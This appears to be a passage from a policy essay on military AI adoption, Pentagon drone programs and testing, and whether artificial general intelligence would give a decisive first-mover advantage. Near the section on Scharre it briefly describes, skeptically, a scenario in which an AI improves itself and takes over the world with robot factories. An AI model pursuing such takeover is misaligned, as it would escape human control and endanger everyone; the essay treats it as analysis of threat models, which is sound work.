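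The follower may do better than this, because it can start reorganizing as soon as it sees what the leader is doing, even before it has the technology. It may do worse if chip controls leave it short of hardware, because fielding will then take longer too.

Fielding times vary widely. Steckler describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the Navy ordered in 2012 and did not clear for operations until 2019. He contrasts it with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone whose maker, a firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in summer 2025. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. Engineers had derived its design from Iran's Shahed drone, so in this case the United States was the fast follower.

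### How the Pentagon uses its time

In the Foreign Affairs essay, Scharre cites Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the opponents' military technology was less than three years apart on average. If so, technical leads cannot explain most of the victories in that period, and skill in using the equipment probably explains more. But an average can hide exceptions. One may be the 1991 Gulf War, in which Scharre thinks American stealth and precision weapons were invaluable.

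Cheap drones are a good test of adoption because they need no secret technology. Ukraine produces four million a year, while the US Army is buying only 50,000. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares the output of a whole country fighting for survival with one service's purchases. Ukrainian factories also use cheap Chinese parts, which the Pentagon restricts, and Steckler finds that they pay workers about a tenth of American wages. Scharre counters that the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. The Army now aims for at least a million drones by 2028, but industry cannot yet build that many.

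In 2023 the Pentagon launched an earlier program, Replicator, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000.

Horowitz, who was at the Pentagon at the time, had argued for ten times the funding for Replicator. Two officials who worked on the program gave Steckler a different explanation for its problems. They said it had no budget of its own and relied on money from the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition, and units received the drones without guidance on how to fight with them. More money would have bought more drones but, by Horowitz's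 own theory, not the organizational capital to use them.

Sometimes a force has the technology but picks a lesser use for it. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone, landed on an aircraft carrier. A stealthy armed successor could have greatly extended the carrier's reach, but the Navy chose a tanker drone that refuels crewed fighters. Scharre thinks it did so to protect pilots' jobs. That motive is hard to prove, and a tanker does let the fighters fly farther. Still, the decision looks a lot like the Royal Navy's early use of carriers to serve its battleships.

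The Army did something similar when it paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the program going until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, says the Army named it the top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the idea.

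Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the human decisions that slow a mission down. He expects a total war against a country like China to weaken most of these obstacles. But the United States would still need factories, substitutes for Chinese parts and new doctrine, and the war might not last long enough for it to develop them.

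Office software has spread much faster. The number of Pentagon personnel using AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, still under half the staff, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The department's own AI platform had almost 1.7 million users in July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Scharre welcomes the early numbers but wants the Pentagon to measure how much people use AI and whether it makes their work faster or more accurate. A user count doesn't measure either, and it gives little evidence of whether the force fights any differently.

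In fall 2025, Horowitz graded the Pentagon's adoption of new technology "C+ to B-" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. He thought senior officers and Congress had recognized the need for large numbers of cheap weapons, and that year's budget law funded much of what he had wanted. But the military had spent most of its budget on small numbers of expensive systems for forty years, and he expected the change to be hard. He believed a lead lasts longer when a technology is expensive and purely military, which made him nervous about today's technologies. He also thought having the best models would not matter if American forces were slow to adopt them.

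Reorganization can also slow adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticizes the decision to move the Defense Department's AI leadership into its research office, arguing that the military will take the move as a sign that AI isn't ready for use.

### Speed and safety testing

A military can also waste a lead by fielding systems that do not work. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI spending, at roughly 0.7 percent of the US defense budget, was far too small to count as an arms race. But he feared that believing in one might lead each side to skip safety tests in a rush to field AI before its competitors, which he called a "race to the bottom."

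One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet still took 25 years from initial concept to first operational deployment.

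AI adds a difficulty because an enemy will look for situations the system's designers never considered. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre described a robot that engineers had trained to detect people walking. The engineers then challenged a group of Marines to reach it undetected from 300 meters away. All of them succeeded, including two who somersaulted the whole distance and one who hid under a cardboard box.

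The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity for testing. Steckler reports that in May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget. By February 2026, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that the department brought in more suppliers of advanced models without expanding its ability to evaluate them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has defended the general approach, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Lawfare).

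Scharre thinks a military can experiment early and buy quickly without sacrificing safety, as long as it finishes testing before deployment. He also thinks testing makes a force more effective, since a system that fails in battle gives no advantage. In 2026 he welcomed a Pentagon board that meets monthly to waive internal rules that slow AI adoption, but he also asked for guardrails, user training and outside evaluators. These aims can conflict, because the board may be asked to waive a testing requirement.

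Horowitz and Steckler suggest limiting the conflict by matching the testing to the system. A force can take more risks with a cheap drone it will soon replace than with a bomber it will keep for decades. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But even a finished system is useless if crews don't trust it. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

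## Whether artificial general intelligence would be an exception

Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a lead in military AI would last, but they base those doubts on older weapons and today's AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks, could be different. A country that had it first might use it to design weapons, run operations and build even better AI before anyone else caught up.

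### What Horowitz has said about AGI

In his 2018 paper *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz left AGI out of his main analysis. He said it would be a special case only if the first country to reach it did clearly better than a fast follower, and he thought so large a lead unlikely.

Two years later, Horowitz wrote that a general algorithm "would give a first mover a substantial advantage." He had in mind an algorithm that could write other algorithms, work in many domains, and learn new things without forgetting old ones. He also mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that the first mover's advantage could be large enough to be calamitous.

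In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview he gave after leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in capability. He said AI might just keep improving, without anyone being able to say when it became AGI. He also said that a technical breakthrough does not mean a government has adopted the technology. He worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs first and that China would reach them later but put them to use faster.

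These statements mostly fit together. The one from 2020 applies only if a single company or country makes a "massive breakthrough", and the other two are about how likely that is and what would follow. The remaining tension is over adoption, because in 2020 he let the advantage follow from the algorithm itself, although under his own theory a military also has to be able to use it. Events have favored the later view. Today's commercial models write software and work in many domains, two of the three abilities he listed in 2020, but they acquired these abilities gradually and rivals stayed only months behind.

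Horowitz thinks AGI could matter a great deal. He told ChinaTalk that if it were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it might produce materials that make aircraft harder to detect on radar, batteries good enough for laser weapons, or new ways to find submarines. But nobody can know in advance which of these would come, or when, and each would be a separate military technology that someone had to build and learn to use.

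### Whether fear of AGI could start a war

If AGI were decisive, a country that expected to lose the race might attack before its rival finished. Horowitz said such an attack would require three assumptions, all of which he doubts: that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worth nothing, and that the attacker can see its rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when.

People disagree about what would count as AGI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new, superhuman form of life. Horowitz thinks people could still be arguing about this in 15 years, because they tend to stop calling something AI once computers can do it. A country could still panic without an agreed definition, because a few months of unusually fast progress by a rival might look as threatening as the rival reaching AGI.

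Coming second would be worthless only if the follower could never catch up and the leader's AGI also made the follower's nuclear weapons useless. Horowitz co-edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could neither destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one attack nor provide a perfect defense against them. Nobody could test such a complicated attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

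Scharre takes a similar view of nuclear weapons. In October 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a disarming strike would have to hit almost every weapon, including missiles on moving trucks and submarines. The attacker would then need missile defenses good enough to stop the rest. He thinks the fear of such a strike is a more realistic problem than the strike itself, and that this fear is probably one reason China is building more nuclear weapons. The assumption that second place is worthless therefore looks weakest for the United States and China, the countries most likely to be in the race, because both have nuclear arsenals.

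Outsiders may find it hard to see how close a rival is to AGI. They already disagree about the gap between models they can test, and a company can keep its best model to itself. An attacker trying to stop a rival might therefore strike too early or too late, or hit the wrong data center. But secrecy can also make a rival more afraid. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but competition gives each side a reason to hide what it has.

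Karl Mueller, another contributor, weakens Horowitz's argument by pointing out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government could attack even if all three assumptions were false. Horowitz partly answers this. He thinks a leader with even a little doubt would rather wait and try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power. An unprovoked attack of this kind would have almost no precedent.

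That answer works less well for sabotage, which demands much less of the attacker and so requires less certainty. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, compared what AI companies might face to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program, which included assassinations and the Stuxnet computer worm. Horowitz replied that hackers probably already attack AI companies every day. Mueller adds that a government may be unable to prove who was behind a covert attack, which makes its threats to retaliate less convincing.

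### What a lead in AGI would buy

A country that reached AGI well ahead of its rivals would still have to turn it into victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this would be harder than it sounds. The paper considers two advantages that AGI might have over human commanders: better decisions and faster ones.

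Better decisions help less than one might expect because the enemy tries to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. AGI might pick the best available gamble and still lose. It could also find the route through a well-prepared defense with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose many lives and vehicles. A new military AGI might also have blind spots, which the enemy would look for.

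Speed could matter more if, for example, swarms of drones overwhelmed a local defense before people could react. Weisiger expects the other side to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and simple nets that catch drones. The leader would have to keep replacing lost equipment, so its factories would limit what its AGI could achieve. Winning battles also does not guarantee a political result. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

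Weisiger concludes that first-mover advantages from AGI would be real but limited. His case is strongest for a war between great powers, where both sides have nuclear weapons and strong defenses. He accepts that the gap between advanced militaries and the rest would grow, so a country without AGI or nuclear weapons could take little comfort from his argument.

Weisiger is less convincing on cyberattacks. He says AGI would have no reliable way to reach a computer that is air-gapped, or separated from outside networks. But Stuxnet was built to spread across air-gapped networks, as Scharre notes in the 80,000 Hours interview. Horowitz calls Stuxnet extremely hard to pull off, so Weisiger may be right that no reliable method exists today, but an AI much better at hacking than people might find one.

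### Scharre on AGI and the size of the American lead

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it was "kind of bonkers" to dismiss the idea that AGI could transform society within a few decades. He said that things he had once expected by 2040 were already happening. But he complained that many accounts of AGI turn into magic at the crucial point. In these accounts, an AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent within hours or months, and takes over the world with robot factories, but nobody explains how it gets around physical limits.

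He expects those limits to persist in war. Missiles and aircraft still take time to cover long distances, and he sees aircraft engines improving only slowly. He thought it might take 30 or 40 years for combat to become too fast for people to manage, mostly because militaries adopt new technology slowly. He made an exception for cyberspace, where software can act without moving anything physical.

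Scharre estimated that the leading American labs were perhaps six to 12 months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. He said a one-year advantage therefore "means nothing."

This goes too far, because a one-year technical lead disappears only if the leader's military takes at least a year longer than its rival's to field the technology. Scharre's comparison shows only that adoption can easily outweigh a lead in models.

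He doesn't currently regard algorithms as a lasting source of advantage, but he said he might change his mind if the leading labs stopped publishing and guarded their methods the way drug companies guard trade secrets.

### The case for a runaway lead

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations rejects the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins outright, but he summarizes the argument for it in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. On this view, once a model can write all the code for its successor, and the successor can do the same for the next one, progress becomes so fast that nobody can catch the leader. Mallaby thinks this view is especially strong at Anthropic.

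The argument for an exception is stronger than a claim that AGI would be powerful, because AGI could weaken the reasons why followers keep up today. A leader could prevent distillation by using its best model for research without selling it. If the leader's progress kept accelerating, copied ideas would go out of date sooner. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a country with more compute could run more of them, and the American advantage in hardware would matter more than it does now.

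Acceleration might also undermine the argument from slow adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a view, associated with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that advanced systems could adapt to an organization and learn on the job. Such an AI could connect itself to a military's old software, rewrite its manuals and train its staff. If so, the slow spread of carriers and tanks would be a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread.

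Mallaby doesn't believe artificial general intelligence would be an exception. He expects fights inside every institution over safety, supervision and liability. Using a model widely also takes data centers and electricity. A better AI could speed up some of this work, such as writing software or preparing a safety case. But it would still need permission to act, and officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting would still have reasons to refuse. A frightened government could overrule them, so the delay is partly a political choice.

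### Whether AI research is speeding up

Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (Defense One, November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research, perhaps in a runaway loop.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a model by Davidson in which automating only some of people's mental work speeds up later adoption. This feedback could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies did, but that result depends on the model's assumptions, and the feedback might turn out to be weak.

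People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, which the same work cites, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity today, but it is a good reason to trust measurements over impressions.

AI could speed up research without starting a runaway loop, which would require the pace to keep rising. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace.

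### What acceleration would have to do

Much depends on the follower. Suppose it starts eight months behind and the leader's research then doubles in speed. The table gives illustrative figures for their positions a year later, with capability measured in months of progress at the old speed.

| Who speeds up | Gap in capability | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 months of old progress | 8 months |
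| Both at once | 8 | 4 months |
| The follower too, once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 16 | 8 months |
| Only the leader | 20 | 10 months |

If the follower speeds up when it reaches the capability level at which the leader did, the lag in the last column stays at eight months, while the gap in capability doubles. The lag also stays the same with a steeper curve. As long as each side's speed depends only on how good its AI already is, the follower goes through the same stages eight months later, so self-improving AI does not by itself make a leader impossible to catch.

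Horowitz's and Scharre's argument would fail only if acceleration left the follower unable to repeat the leader's progress or let the leader do lasting damage before the follower caught up. The follower might be unable to repeat that progress because it lacked the chips or because the leader kept its methods and best models secret. To do lasting damage, the leader would need a large enough advantage in capability within those eight months, and its forces would have to start using the new capability within months. The capability would also have to survive countermeasures and, against a country like China, get around nuclear deterrence.

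Cyberattacks are the most likely route, because they need few new weapons and Scharre expects automation to come fastest in cyber operations. The leader in AI might use them to cripple a rival's AI research and extend a temporary lead. Nuclear deterrence would make this risky too, since the victim could treat a large enough attack as an act of war.

Governments have to prepare without knowing how fast AI will improve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND paper that advises the United States to keep its options open for this reason. RAND's recommendations include better ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad and an overhaul of the country's security institutions so that they can use it. The overhaul would be useful even if research did not accelerate, but acceleration would leave much less time to carry it out.
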